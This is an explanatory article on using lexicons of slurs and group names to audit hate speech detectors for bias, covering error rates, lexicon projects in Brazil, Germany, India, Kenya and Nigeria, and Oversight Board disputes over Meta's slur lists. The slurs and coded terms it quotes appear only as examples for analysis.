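# Using Lists of Slurs and Group Names to Test Hate Speech Detectors for Bias

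## Slurs, identity terms and how a detector comes to link groups with hate

A hate speech detector is a program that labels or scores a text as hateful. Social media companies, newspapers with comment sections and AI developers use detectors to decide which texts to remove or pass to a human reviewer, and social scientists use them to estimate how much hate circulates online and whom it targets. Some of the mistakes detectors make depend on which group a text mentions. Auditors look for these mistakes with a lexicon, a curated list that labels each word by type and often notes what it means and where people use it.

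*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors wrongly flagged texts about gay people as hateful, such as "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave a language model called Hy4 Preview the hateful sentence "Women are just so sickening." The model labelled it not hateful, but labelled the same sentence hateful when it named any of six other groups, among them Muslims, immigrants and trans people.

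Labelling harmless text as hateful is over-flagging, and labelling hateful text as harmless is missed hate. Each has a standard measure, the false-positive rate (FPR) and the false-negative rate (FNR):

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{harmless texts flagged}}{\text{all harmless texts}} \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{\text{hateful texts not flagged}}{\text{all hateful texts}}$$

Neither rate measures the share of flags that are correct, which also depends on how many of the texts are hateful. On Becker and colleagues' texts about gay people, Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, flagged 87 hateful texts and 508 harmless ones, so about one flag in seven was correct.

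Over-flagging mainly harms the people moderation is supposed to protect. A platform that removes posts because they contain "gay" or "Muslim" removes what gay and Muslim users write about their own lives, along with posts that quote an insult to answer it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial services, cites research linking the wrongful removal of disability-related posts to self-censorship and withdrawal from platforms. Missed hate leaves its targets exposed to abuse, and some of them also leave the platform. It also distorts research because, as Wang and Song point out, anyone who counts hateful posts by target will under-report hatred of women if their detector misses it.

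### From text to label

Most detectors give each text a score between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the detector chooses a threshold, and any text that scores above it is labelled "hateful". Hartmann and colleagues illustrate this with a blog post that scores 0.74 against a threshold of 0.65, so the platform may delete it or send it to a moderator. At a threshold of 0.8, the same post would have passed. Lowering the threshold catches more hate but also flags more harmless text, so a detector's error rate can be measured only once a threshold has been set. Commercial services usually return several scores, one for each sub-category of abuse, and let the customer choose the threshold. Some of them score "toxicity", a broader category that includes rudeness towards anybody.

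The choice of threshold can strongly affect how often detectors wrongly flag texts about gay people. Becker and colleagues were replicating an earlier study, and they set each detector's threshold at the point where it did best overall on their data. The large number of wrong flags did not appear when they reran the test on the earlier study's results, so they attribute it to their own thresholds. But the detectors could still be partly responsible. If one threshold applies to texts about every group, and harmless texts about gay people cross it far more often than harmless texts about any other group, then the detectors were probably already giving those texts higher scores.

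As of December 2026, platforms and researchers use several kinds of detector. A fine-tuned classifier is a language model, often BERT, that developers train first on general text and then on posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. Commercial moderation services such as Amazon Comprehend and OpenAI's moderation service give customers a model's scores but not its weights or, usually, its training data. Perspective API, another such service, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021 and became a standard tool in research on online abuse. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

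The newest kind of detector is the prompted language model. The operator writes an instruction that describes hate speech and lists the permitted labels, and the model returns a label, sometimes with a confidence figure and a reason. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reports in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that Meta and other companies are moving towards such models for moderation. The confidence figure cannot always replace a classifier's score. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the four models that Wang and Song tested, gave a confidence of 0.9 or more on 84% of its mistakes, so a threshold on that figure would catch few of them.

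### The words in a lexicon

A slur is a word that demeans people for belonging to a group. An identity term names a group without demeaning it, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "Luo" (an ethnic group in Kenya). *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection* (Maronikolakis, Köksal and Schütze, 2023) presents a lexicon for Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya that calls identity terms "target group denotations". The lexicon also includes neutral words that often appear in hateful contexts, such as the German *Frauenquote*, a quota for women. Not all papers use "identity term" this way. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the research, counts slurs among the identity terms, so a reader comparing papers has to check what each one's list contains.

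Some words belong to more than one type. Gay men in Germany call themselves *Schwule*, and others use the word against them, so Maronikolakis and colleagues label it as both a slur and a group name. Other words look harmless to outsiders, such as *Goldstücke* ("gold pieces"), which hostile posters in Germany use to mock refugees. A detector can easily miss such a coded term because it has learned the word almost entirely from texts about something else.

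### How a group's name becomes evidence of hate

The problem starts with how rare harmful posts are. Garg and colleagues estimate that they make up no more than 3% of tweets, so labeling 10,000 random tweets would yield at most about 300 harmful examples. Developers therefore search for hate instead of relying on random samples. Some collect posts that match a preset list of slurs and inflammatory topics. Others label a small random sample, take keywords or user names from its harmful posts, and use those to find more.

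Hateful posts tend to name the people they attack. Collecting training data by searching for slurs and hostile hashtags brings in these posts but leaves out most of the ordinary posts that mention the same people. Suppose that 1,000 posts on a platform name a certain group, and 100 of them are hateful. If the search finds 80 of the hateful posts and 20 of the harmless ones, then 80% of the posts naming the group in the training data are hateful, compared with 10% on the platform.

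Training then turns this proportion into a rule. The simplest kind of classifier gives each word $i$ a weight $w_i$ and computes the score as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the word occurs in the post and 0 if it does not, and $b$ is a constant. After each training post, the procedure changes the weight of every word in that post by a small multiple of $y-p$, where $y$ is 1 for a hateful post and 0 for a harmless one. Hateful posts push the weights of their words up and harmless posts push them down. If nothing else constrains the weights, they settle where the average score of the training posts containing a word equals the share of those posts that are hateful, which in the example is 0.8. The group's name need not take all the credit, since slurs in the same posts can absorb some of it. But insults vary from post to post while the name recurs, so the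 name tends to end up with a good deal of weight of its own. A fine-tuned language model reads words in context and has far more weights to adjust, but it faces the same incentive.

Real training data can be as lopsided as the invented example. HateXplain is a widely used collection of short posts labelled by human annotators. Hartmann and colleagues searched it for the neutral terms for marginalised groups on their own list and found that 85% of the sentences containing one were labelled "hate speech". A detector that flagged every such sentence because of the term alone would be right about 85% of them. It is unclear whether the services in the audit were trained on similar data, because most of the companies do not disclose what they used.

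Annotators can strengthen the link between groups and hate, or create others like it. Garg and colleagues describe work by Sap and colleagues in which tweets in African-American English were more likely to carry a toxic label, and annotators who knew the author's dialect or race were more likely to choose "non-toxic". Collecting data by searching for hate can also introduce accidental patterns. In one widely used Twitter dataset, a single author wrote about 99% of the racist tweets, so a detector trained on it may have learned as much about that person's habits as about racism.

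The best evidence that training data cause the link comes from experiments that change the data. In a 2018 experiment that Garg and colleagues describe, Dixon and colleagues added harmless Wikipedia statements to a training set, at lengths where harmless examples were scarce. False-positive rates for identity terms fell, and false-negative rates did not become more uneven between terms. Garg and colleagues warn, however, that Dixon's team measured success on artificial sentences built from a fixed list of terms, which could hide any new bias from the added text. Kennedy and colleagues reduced over-flagging without changing the data, by adding a training penalty that grew with the square of the importance the model gave each identity term.

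The same process explains why detectors miss some hateful posts. A slur that never appears in the training data adds nothing to a post's score, and the detector scores a coded term by its innocent meaning. A detector that relies on group names will also tend to miss hateful posts that don't contain them.

This explanation fits the missed sentence about women less well. Hy4 Preview flags the same sentence as hateful when it names any other group in the test, and nobody outside the company knows what labelled posts, if any, were used to train it. Wang and Song leave the cause open, but suggest examining the text such models are trained on and whether later safety training gives some groups more weight than others.

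### What a critic may mean by bias

When some critics call a detector biased, they mean that a group's name, such as "Muslim", raises the score whatever the rest of the sentence contains. To check this, an auditor uses an attribution method, such as LIME or SHAP, to score how much each word contributed to a decision, then looks up the most influential words in a lexicon. Slurs are expected among these words, but identity terms suggest that the detector may have this bias.

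Bias can also mean unequal error rates between groups. To measure this, an auditor takes real posts that people have labelled, sorts them by the group they mention, and compares the false-positive and false-negative rates. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this comparison assumes that the labels are right and that the posts about each group are equally hard to judge. If the posts about one group include more borderline cases, its error rates will be higher even if group names don't affect the detector's output.

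Another complaint may be that a detector treats sentences differently when they differ only in the group they name. A swap test checks for this by changing the group name and comparing the outputs. Auditors often use templates, which are sentences with a blank that they fill with one identity term after another. Because the rest of the sentence stays fixed, any difference in the output comes from the name or from how it fits that sentence. Some sentences evoke a stereotype about one group and make little sense about another, so auditors try to exclude them.

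All three tests count as lexicon audits when a lexicon supplies the words or selects the posts. They can give conflicting results for the same detector without any of them being wrong. A detector that raises the score by the same amount for every group's name relies heavily on names but passes every swap test. Another detector might score swapped sentences the same and still over-flag one group's posts, because members of that group more often use reclaimed slurs, words coined against them that they now use without contempt. A swap test can also find a small gap in scores that rarely moves a real post across the threshold. So a claim that a detector is or isn't biased means little unless the reader knows which test it is based on.

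*Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a systematic review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies of hate speech detection published between 2017 and 2025. Only 20 of the studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, though those from after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones. Only 17 fully addressed implicit hate, which is expressed through stereotype, sarcasm or coded language and often contains no slur for a detector to find.

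## Building word lists with people who know the local language and politics

A word that demeans people in one country may be harmless in another, so auditors cannot simply borrow a list from elsewhere. In *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) ran a detector trained on HateXplain, whose posts are in American English, on tweets from Nigeria. The detector gave very high hate scores to tweets containing the Hausa for "how are you?", because one word of the greeting looks like an American slur for Jews. In *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem with XTREMESPEECH, their collection of hostile posts from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. Models trained on posts from one country were generally poor at judging how extreme posts from the other three were.

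### HATELEXICON

HATELEXICON, the lexicon that Maronikolakis and colleagues made for the same four countries, came from thirteen annotators: three in Brazil, four in Germany, four in India and two in Kenya. The researchers paid them all the same rate, above the minimum wage in every country. Each annotator supplied words with a short description, in Brazilian Portuguese, English, German, Hindi or Swahili. The researchers suggested looking through hateful hashtags and groups on social media but let the annotators choose their own sources, to draw on what they already knew. Annotators from the same country then checked one another's entries. XTREMESPEECH had relied on thirteen fact-checkers with the same split between countries, so the two groups may be the same people, though the researchers do not say so.

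| Label | Brazil | Germany | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 30 | 4 | 3 | 21 |
| Identity term | 4 | 3 | 7 | 29 |
| Slur | 11 | 18 | 35 | 43 |
| Neutral and identity term | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Neutral and slur | 0 | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| Identity term and slur | 0 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Sum of these rows | 45 | 49 | 46 | 113 |
| Published total | 45 | 50 | 50 | 116 |

For Germany, India and Kenya, the published totals are higher than the sums by eight words altogether. Annotators could give a word any combination of labels, but the published counts have no row for words with all three labels, which may explain some of the gap.

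The lists are also uneven. Two Kenyans supplied more than twice as many words as four Germans, so a list's length is a poor measure of how much hate a country has. Maronikolakis and colleagues acknowledge that none of the lists is exhaustive, because time and money ran out. For an audit, the mix of labels matters more than the length. Testing for over-flagging requires identity terms. Kenya's list has 43, including those with a second label, and Brazil's has four.

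After talking to the annotators, the researchers allowed a word to have two labels. *Schwule*, for example, is both a name for gay men and an insult. If the lexicon listed it only as a slur, an auditor would not question a detector that reacted to it, even in posts by gay men about their own lives. Listing it only as a group's name would lead the auditor to see bias in a detector that had correctly learned that the word can be an insult.

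The four teams seem to have differed in how they used the option of giving an entry two labels. About half of the German entries have two, compared with one Indian entry and no Brazilian ones. The Indian list labels the English word "peaceful" only as a slur, with the note "Muslim people", although most people use the word in its ordinary sense. An auditor who relied on that label would find no fault with a detector that reacted to the word in any post.

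Only an insider would have put "peaceful" on the list. Hostile posters in India use it sarcastically for Muslims, apparently playing on the phrase "religion of peace". A foreign researcher could take it for a compliment, even after checking a dictionary. The same is true of *Goldstücke*, a mocking German name for refugees. The second meaning is obvious only to someone who has seen these words in hostile posts and knows whom the posters dislike.

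Brazil's list includes the neutral word *hora* ("hour"), which is one of the ten most frequent words in the Brazilian posts that the XTREMESPEECH fact-checkers labelled dangerous. A detector trained on such posts could come to treat *hora* as a sign of hate, just as it could with a group's name. Labelling the word neutral helps an auditor recognise this error.

Maronikolakis and colleagues tested the lexicon by using it to choose training examples. They trained small detectors on German and Hindi posts from an existing dataset. For some detectors they picked the posts at random, and for others they first took every post that contained a slur or identity term from the lexicon. They compared the detectors by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses hate or flags harmless text. With 96 training posts, using the lexicon raised the score from 0.46 to 0.52 in Hindi and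 from 0.53 to 0.55 in German.

The German gain is smaller than the variation between runs with random posts, so it may be due to chance. The Hindi gain is more convincing, but part of it may come from the lexicon filtering out bad examples rather than from cultural knowledge. The researchers found that posts chosen with the lexicon were easier to classify, and that many of the posts not chosen were ambiguous or contained only a user name.

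### Other ways of choosing the words

Tonneau and colleagues compiled their own Nigerian list from lexicons in earlier research, online dictionaries such as Naija Lingo, and the knowledge of Nigerian colleagues. The list has 89 words: 28 in Yoruba, 26 in English, 12 in Hausa, 11 in Nigerian Pidgin, 7 in Igbo, and 5 that combine an insult with a reference to a particular group. They published every word, with translations and sources for most of the non-English ones.

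Tonneau and colleagues call all 89 words slurs, but many are general insults like "stupid", "liar" and "useless", which don't demean anyone for belonging to a group. This did little harm to their project, because they wanted the words to find tweets for annotators to label. An auditor who borrowed the list to check whether a detector recognises slurs would have to remove the general insults first.

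They also made a list of communities, starting with 27 candidate names and keeping twelve groups, mainly those that Nigerian Twitter users mention most. The word "women" appeared in about 490 of every 100,000 tweets. The researchers dropped two ethnic groups, the Tiv and the Ijaw, whose names appeared in about four and six of every 100,000. Dropping rarely mentioned groups saves money when collecting hateful tweets, but an audit based on the list would not show how detectors treat the Tiv. For each community they kept, the researchers added 50 random tweets that named it, so that a detector trained on the data would not learn to link the name with hate. Three annotators labelled each tweet and the majority decided the label, but Tonneau and colleagues do not describe a similar vote on the words themselves.

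Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) consulted far more people for *AfriHate*, a collection of tweets in 15 African languages. Their first searches found little hate in some of the languages, including Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, so they asked native speakers for more hateful, abusive or controversial words. Then they approached social media influencers, whose followers added words through an anonymous form. These followers came from varied backgrounds, which broadened the vocabulary. The team also took words from two published collections, by PeaceTech Lab and Hatebase. Native speakers reviewed the lists before the team used them to search, and the team released its lexicons on GitHub.

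These lists differ even more in length than those in HATELEXICON. The team searched with 626 hateful or abusive words for Kinyarwanda, the language of Rwanda, but only 36 for Swahili, which people speak in at least seven countries. Even with search words from native speakers, most of the Hausa tweets in a trial sample were harmless, because some of the words are insults in one part of Nigeria and ordinary words in another. *Aboki*, for example, means "friend" in the north but can be an insult in the south.

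Uli is a browser plug-in that hides abusive words from its user, and its makers wanted the words to come from people who had faced the abuse. In *…the tool is under development…* (2023), team member Cheshta Arora describes an online workshop for gathering slurs from activists, academics and others. There were long silences, and the organisers closed the session half an hour early. Participants wondered how complete such a list could be. They also doubted that software could tell an abusive use of a slur from a casual one, or from its use by people who had reclaimed it. The team then switched to smaller groups.

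In *The Uli Dataset*, Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023) report that more than thirty activists and researchers took part in interviews and focus groups, and that the slurs came from this group. The team used the slurs to find tweets in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, which activists then labelled for gendered abuse. The annotators worked in pairs, and each pair did two or three rounds of labelling a hundred posts and discussing their disagreements. Annotators had been imagining different contexts for the same post, so the team split the question of whether a post was abusive into two, depending on whether its target was a person of marginalised gender. All but one of the annotators are co-authors of the paper.

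Uli's list is public, and the Mozilla Foundation describes how researchers, activists and feminist organisations added notes on each slur's meaning, usage and severity. The list may be too broad for auditing a platform. The people Uli's team interviewed did not mind if the plug-in hid too much, since it changes only what its own user sees, but a platform that hides too much silences other people.

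Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission (NCIC), a state body with a mandate to promote peace between ethnic groups, released *Hatelex A Lexicon of Hate Speech Terms In Kenya* in April 2022, four months before a general election. Fear of violence has marked every Kenyan election since 2007, according to The Conversation. The commission says the list is a resource for identifying and analysing hate speech online and in physical spaces. Mwakilishi's *NCIC Declares Hatupangwingwi, Kihii, Mende and 22 Other Words as Hate Speech* (2022) reports that the list has 25 words and quotes the commission's chairman, Samuel Kobia, who called them "coded messages".

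The public dispute was about what the list meant in law. Mbuthia (2022), in *Hatupangwingwi, Mende, Chunga Kura among words declared as hate speech by NCIC*, reported that using the words could lead to legal action. According to Nation's *Explaining Hatelex, a lexicon of hate speech terms in Kenya*, the commission had only collected words that its research found being used hatefully, and the list was "not a legal list" of banned terms. The Standard argued that the commission had no authority to ban words, and called the list a mishmash. The list ranged from words for outright crimes, such as "kill" and "eliminate", to tribal stereotypes and words for weeds and cockroaches.

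An auditor could still learn much from the list, because it records coded language that Kenyan politicians were using at the time. But a state body that warns politicians against using certain words during a campaign also influences that campaign. Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues worked with independent fact-checkers because they did not want governments or companies to control the definition of hate. An official list can also serve as a starting point. Code for Africa (2022), a civic technology organisation, merged the commission's terms with its own and had its analysts add more. By late 2022 the organisation had 169 words and phrases, which it used to flag posts about the election.

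A language model can now do much of the compiling. For *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) downloaded every English, French and Greek term that volunteer editors of the online dictionary Wiktionary had marked as derogatory, offensive or vulgar. They then removed general insults and words that demean no particular group, by hand for Greek and using Claude Sonnet 3.7 under human supervision for English and French. The model also wrote a description of each remaining word, including any harmless meanings. The final vocabularies, released with the code, have 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek entries.

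Two legal experts checked all of the Greek entries but only 10% of the English and French ones, and corrected them where necessary. They were satisfied with more than 90% of the entries they checked, and most of the rest needed only minor corrections. If the unchecked entries are equally good, up to about 350 of the English ones still need some correction. That is a small drawback for a list fifteen times as long as all of HATELEXICON. But the method can only find words that Wiktionary's volunteers have noticed and marked, and they could easily miss a local use such as "peaceful".

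The vocabularies improved detection. When Liartis and colleagues added one to a detector based on Claude, its F1 score rose from 0.84 to 0.90 in English and by 0.02 in French and Greek. Telling the model to look for slurs without giving it a vocabulary helped less, so the descriptions seem to have supplied information that the model lacked or did not use.

### A procedure for building a list

An auditor who needs a new list can combine what worked in these projects and avoid some of what did not.

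1. Recruit people who know the language, the politics and the groups concerned, and pay them. For XTREMESPEECH, anthropologists interviewed the candidates about local affairs and chose fact-checkers who did not work for social media companies or large media corporations. The recruits should also differ from one another. Both of the Kenyan fact-checkers were men, and two men may not know many of the slurs that Kenyan women receive.

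2. Collect words in several ways. Small groups and anonymous forms may suit people who would rather not repeat slurs in front of strangers. Annotators can also mark the offending words in real posts, as some of Muhammad and colleagues' annotators did for Hausa. Ask for the names of groups as well as slurs, including informal names such as *wakalee*, which Kenyans use for the Kalenjin. Set a minimum number of words for each group, so that small groups do not drop out as the Tiv did.

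3. Give each sense and place its own entry. The Hausa word *mallam* means "teacher" and is a mark of respect in northern Nigeria, but southerners use it to disparage northerners in general. A single entry with two labels would tell an auditor that the word is sometimes derogatory, but not where. Even a region can be too large a unit. In Tattle's *Context Matters* (2024), from the organisation behind Uli, the annotator Dharini Priscilla says that many Tamil slurs change from one city to the next.

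4. Have a second person label every entry without seeing the first person's answer, then discuss the differences. The XTREMESPEECH team did this with posts and measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Annotators scored 0.69 on which group a post attacked but only 0.23 on how extreme it was, so a lexicon's notes on severity probably deserve less trust than its notes on targets. Sometimes the labels themselves are at fault. The two Kenyans disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and Kalenjin were minorities. One thought so because most other ethnic groups were pitted against them, while the other pointed to their numbers and political power. The team added a new label, "large ethnic group", and had the annotators relabel all the posts that the change might affect. In the finished dataset, it applies to 45% of the Kenyan targets.

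5. Record the harmless uses of every slur. The Greek word for "sister" is also a slur against gay men, and an auditor needs both meanings to judge whether a flag is wrong. Quotation, self-description and reclaimed use belong in the entry too. Liartis and colleagues found that Wiktionary lags behind on reclaimed slurs, so the descriptions their model wrote often treated friendly uses as derogatory. They corrected these where they could. People from the group concerned are better placed to write this part of an entry than a dictionary or a model.

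6. Date every entry and keep revising. In Capital FM's *Madoadoa, Operation Linda Kura, Fumigation, Hatupangwingwi are hate speech terms, NCIC says* (2022), Kobia explains that the commission chose words for how people were using them in the 2022 campaigns. "Linda kura" means "protect the vote", which would be an unremarkable slogan in another year. The commission is now leading a new crackdown before the 2027 election, as allAfrica's *NCIC-Led Alliance Launches Coordinated Crackdown On Hate Speech Ahead of 2027 Polls* (2026) reports, and politicians may well have found new code by then. Revision need not take long: Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2023) describes a two-week drive that added more than fifty words in Malayalam and over 300 notes on slurs.

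### Whether to publish the list

Publishing a list of slurs might teach people new ways to insult others, but Maronikolakis and colleagues say it adds very little harm because their annotators recorded words that were already in wide use. Listing the names of groups might also draw attention to people who are already targets. The researchers argue that understanding the abuse these groups face better will do more good than harm in the long run.

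The argument that publishing slurs does little harm because they are already widely used is convincing for well-known slurs. People in Germany who want to insult gay men already know the words. The argument is weaker for local words, since a slur that everyone knows in one Tamil-speaking city may be new to people in the next. It also doesn't address the main problem with coded terms. These are useful to hostile posters only while moderators fail to recognise them, so publishing one warns those posters to switch to another. They may switch without the warning, though. Tattle's *Why We Built Uli's Redaction of Slurs Feature* describes how people already misspell slurs or use English words that sound like Hindi or Tamil ones.

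A more serious danger is that someone will use the list as a filter. A platform that deleted every post containing a listed word would remove posts in which northern Nigerians address a teacher as *mallam* or Indians call an afternoon peaceful. Muhammad and colleagues note that such keyword matching has already led to censorship in parts of the Global South. The Uli team worried that trolls might turn its slur filter against marginalised people. Cheshta Arora recalls that when the team raised this with one activist, the activist dismissed the concern, saying nobody would care as long as the tool helped the people under attack.

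Keeping a list secret also stops outsiders from reusing its words or correcting its mistakes. The Nigerian list, AfriHate and Code for Africa's database all reused words that others had published. It is probably best to publish the list with notes on what each word means, where it is used and when it is harmless, but to hold back some of the newest coded terms for testing so that developers cannot train a detector on the exact words an auditor will try.

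## Disputes over Meta's slur lists

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses secret lists of slurs to decide which posts to remove. Outsiders know some of the listed words through appeals to the Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on individual posts and ask how a word came to be listed. The Board's decisions are the best public record of how slur lists go wrong in practice, but they can't be used to measure how often this happens because the Board hears only some of the cases that users appeal or Meta refers to it.

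### How a word gets onto a list

According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022), regional teams study what a word means locally and how often it appears on Meta's platforms. They must collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content that contain it. Policy teams then check the proposal to list the word against Meta's rules. In a reply to the Board, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures of Derogatory Words in Arabic*, Meta said that public policy and communications staff also review the word, considering government regulation and local culture.

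Each list covers a "market", which is a combination of countries and languages or dialects. The Southern Cone market, for example, covers Spanish posts from Argentina, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay, while a French post from Argentina goes to reviewers for the French markets. But if a post contains a slur in a different language from the rest of the text, Meta's software flags the post for reviewers in every market.

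Reviewers are supposed to allow a listed word when people apply it to themselves, use it positively, use it in another sense, or report, discuss or condemn it. If the context is unclear, they lean towards removing the post.

Meta has changed parts of this process since it published the description in August 2022. The page still defines a slur as an "inherently offensive" word used as an insult for a protected characteristic, such as race or religion. In May 2023 Meta changed its rules to define slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" against people because of such a characteristic. It also admitted to the Board that its old way of choosing words relied on subjective criteria, focused on offensiveness and left too little documentation.

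Meta says it audits every list once a year. Under a method it first tried in 2023, staff look at a word's history and use, then measure how many posts in a sample fall under the exceptions. Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025) says the company runs extra audits around elections and during crises.

### Wrongly listed words

In February 2023, two days after earthquakes that killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, a former member of parliament from the ruling party confronted Istanbul's opposition mayor and called him *İngiliz uşağı*, "servant of the British". Three independent news outlets posted videos of the confrontation. The posts were viewed more than 1.1 million times before Meta removed them for containing a listed slur.

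The phrase accuses someone of serving British or Western interests, and Turkish speakers have used it against their leaders since Ottoman times. In *Political dispute ahead of Turkish elections* (2023), the Board found that the phrase was political criticism and did not attack anyone for belonging to a protected group. Meta had already restored the posts and removed the phrase from its slur list, along with others that combined "servant" with a nationality. The phrase had been on the list since at least 2021, but Meta had no record of when or why it was added.

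Extra checking did not catch the mistake. Moderators reviewed the three posts a total of eight times and found a violation in six of those reviews. Meta then put the posts through another system meant to prevent wrongful removals, which also failed to prevent these. Because the moderators were correctly applying a list that was itself wrong, their agreement is poor evidence that a word belongs on the list they were all following.

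Meta gave the Oversight Board full access to its lists as they stood in early 2023, and the Board found many questionable entries across markets. Some seemed to be insults that did not discriminate against any group, much like the general insults that Tonneau and colleagues counted as slurs in their Nigerian list. The Board did not publish the words or say how many there were.

The Kenyan case concerned *tugeges*, a word whose use had changed. It is the plural of a Kikuyu word for someone so confused that they gape at the world. During the 2022 election, people used it for Kikuyu voters who they thought had not considered the consequences of their vote. Meta added it to the slur list for its Swahili markets in January 2024, with the definition "retarded Kikuyu". A year later, a Facebook user wrote it in a comment mocking supporters of Rigathi Gachagua, a Kikuyu politician and former deputy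 president. Meta's software removed the comment without human review, and a moderator rejected the user's appeal.

In June 2025 the Oversight Board asked Meta about the word. Meta investigated, found that people now also used it to target politicians for their political role, and took it off its slur list in July. It restored the comment five months after the user posted it, and the Board formally overturned the decision to remove the comment in December. According to the Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, the word had come to mean a person of any ethnicity who follows a politician without thinking. Kenya's cohesion commission had warned that the word "demeans and dehumanizes people", but its official lexicon does not include it.

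The Board thought that *tugeges* could have met Meta's definition of a slur in 2022, but not by the time of the comment and arguably not when Meta listed it. Meta kept it on the list for eighteen months. A yearly audit should have covered the word at least once in that time, but Meta told the Board that how often it runs audits depends on how it allocates resources, including regional experts.

### A word that Meta declined to list

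Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, the Polish far-right alliance Confederation posted a meme that called a Black migrant a *murzyn*, a Polish word for a Black person. Ten users reported it for hate speech, but Meta left it up. The company had decided in 2023 not to add the word to its slur list, reasoning that the word had historically been neutral, although people could use it with contempt, and that listing it might lead to the removal of harmless posts because it resembled other words.

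A majority of the Board disagreed in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) and asked Meta to add the word to its Polish list. They pointed out that the word once meant "slave" and appears in proverbs that imply Black people are inferior or unclean. In 2020, the Polish Language Council advised against using it in public, and the main Polish dictionaries now describe it as offensive. The majority found it especially compelling that Black people in Poland consider the word derogatory and harmful.

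The minority accepted that people may find the word offensive, but said this was not enough to ban it. They wanted evidence that using it had been, and still was, an intrinsic part of discrimination, oppression or violence. The two sides disagreed partly about how the word is used in Polish and partly about how much harm a word must do to count as a slur. The majority's evidence is strong if a slur is any word that demeans people for belonging to a group, but the case is less clear under Meta's narrower definition.

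Meta reassessed the word and chose neither of the Board's positions. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta classified *murzyn* as a "proxy term", a word that people often use in place of a protected group's name, effectively treating it as an identity term. An attack on "murzyns" would break the rules in the same way as an attack on Black people, but the word alone would not. The Board's majority said that Meta's rules would have allowed the meme without the word, so a new meme with a similar message would probably stay up under the new classification.

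Some Board members who saw the lists in 2023 were concerned that they left out hate speech terms one would expect to find. Lists for some markets ran to several pages, while others were much shorter. Even a complete list of words would not catch all hate speech. In *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, the Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two pieces of content that used emojis.

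### Listed words with several senses

A word can belong on a list and still be harmless in many of the posts that contain it. Whether it is harmful sometimes depends on where it is used. In May 2021 a Facebook user in South Africa criticised Black people who, in the user's view, thought that living among white people raised their status. The post called them the k-word, a slur that white South Africans historically used against Black people. Facebook, as the company was then called, removed the post, and the Board upheld the removal in *South Africa slurs*.

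The k-word has the same Arabic origin as *kafir*, which means "non-believer", and differs from it by one letter. In an earlier case from India, the Board ordered Facebook to restore a post containing *kafir*. A global ban on both spellings would remove religious discussion along with racist abuse.

The South African user said the post was meant to encourage introspection. A few Board members thought it should count as self-referential because it criticised privileged members of the targeted group. The majority noted that the user wrote "you" throughout and never claimed to belong to that group. The user's profile picture showed a Black person, but a picture does not prove who wrote a post. Outside experts had told Facebook not to guess users' race or collect information about it. A moderator may therefore have to apply an exception for members of a group without knowing whether the user belongs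 to it.

In other cases the post's purpose should have been obvious. In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of derogatory words for effeminate men, among them *zamel*. The caption said the aim was "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms". Five moderators fluent in Arabic reviewed the post, and three decided it broke the rules. Meta could not explain why, because moderators do not record their reasons. The company restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the removal and asked for another review.

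After the Oversight Board took up this case, Meta removed *zamel* from its general Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. The Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) does not explain how Meta reached that decision. The change would not have solved this user's problem, because Meta had matched the post to both markets and the user was discussing the slur, which the rules allow anywhere.

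Meta continued to make similar mistakes. In June 2026 the Board published *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), about five posts that Meta had removed and then restored when the Board asked about them. One was a Hindi video about Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century revolutionary. *Chamar* has long been an insult for Dalits, who are at the bottom of the Indian caste system, but it was also part of the man's name. Another was a comment from Ecuador that greeted a friend as "my *cholo*". The word has been an insult for Indigenous and mixed-race people of lower social standing, but Ecuadorians often use it affectionately.

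The other three posts came from a Greek drag performer, a Turkish speaker in Berlin and two rappers in the United States. The performer and the Turkish speaker used slurs for gay men to describe themselves, a practice researchers have studied. Meta accepted in its *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) that all five removals were mistakes. Only one of the posts was in English.

A listed word can even affect text that does not contain it. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* describes a Brazilian user who posted nine images about lesbian couples of older generations, whose relationships people usually describe as close friendships. Two images contained *sapatão*, a slur for lesbians that the user said she was reclaiming. Meta removed a different image, which contained no slur.

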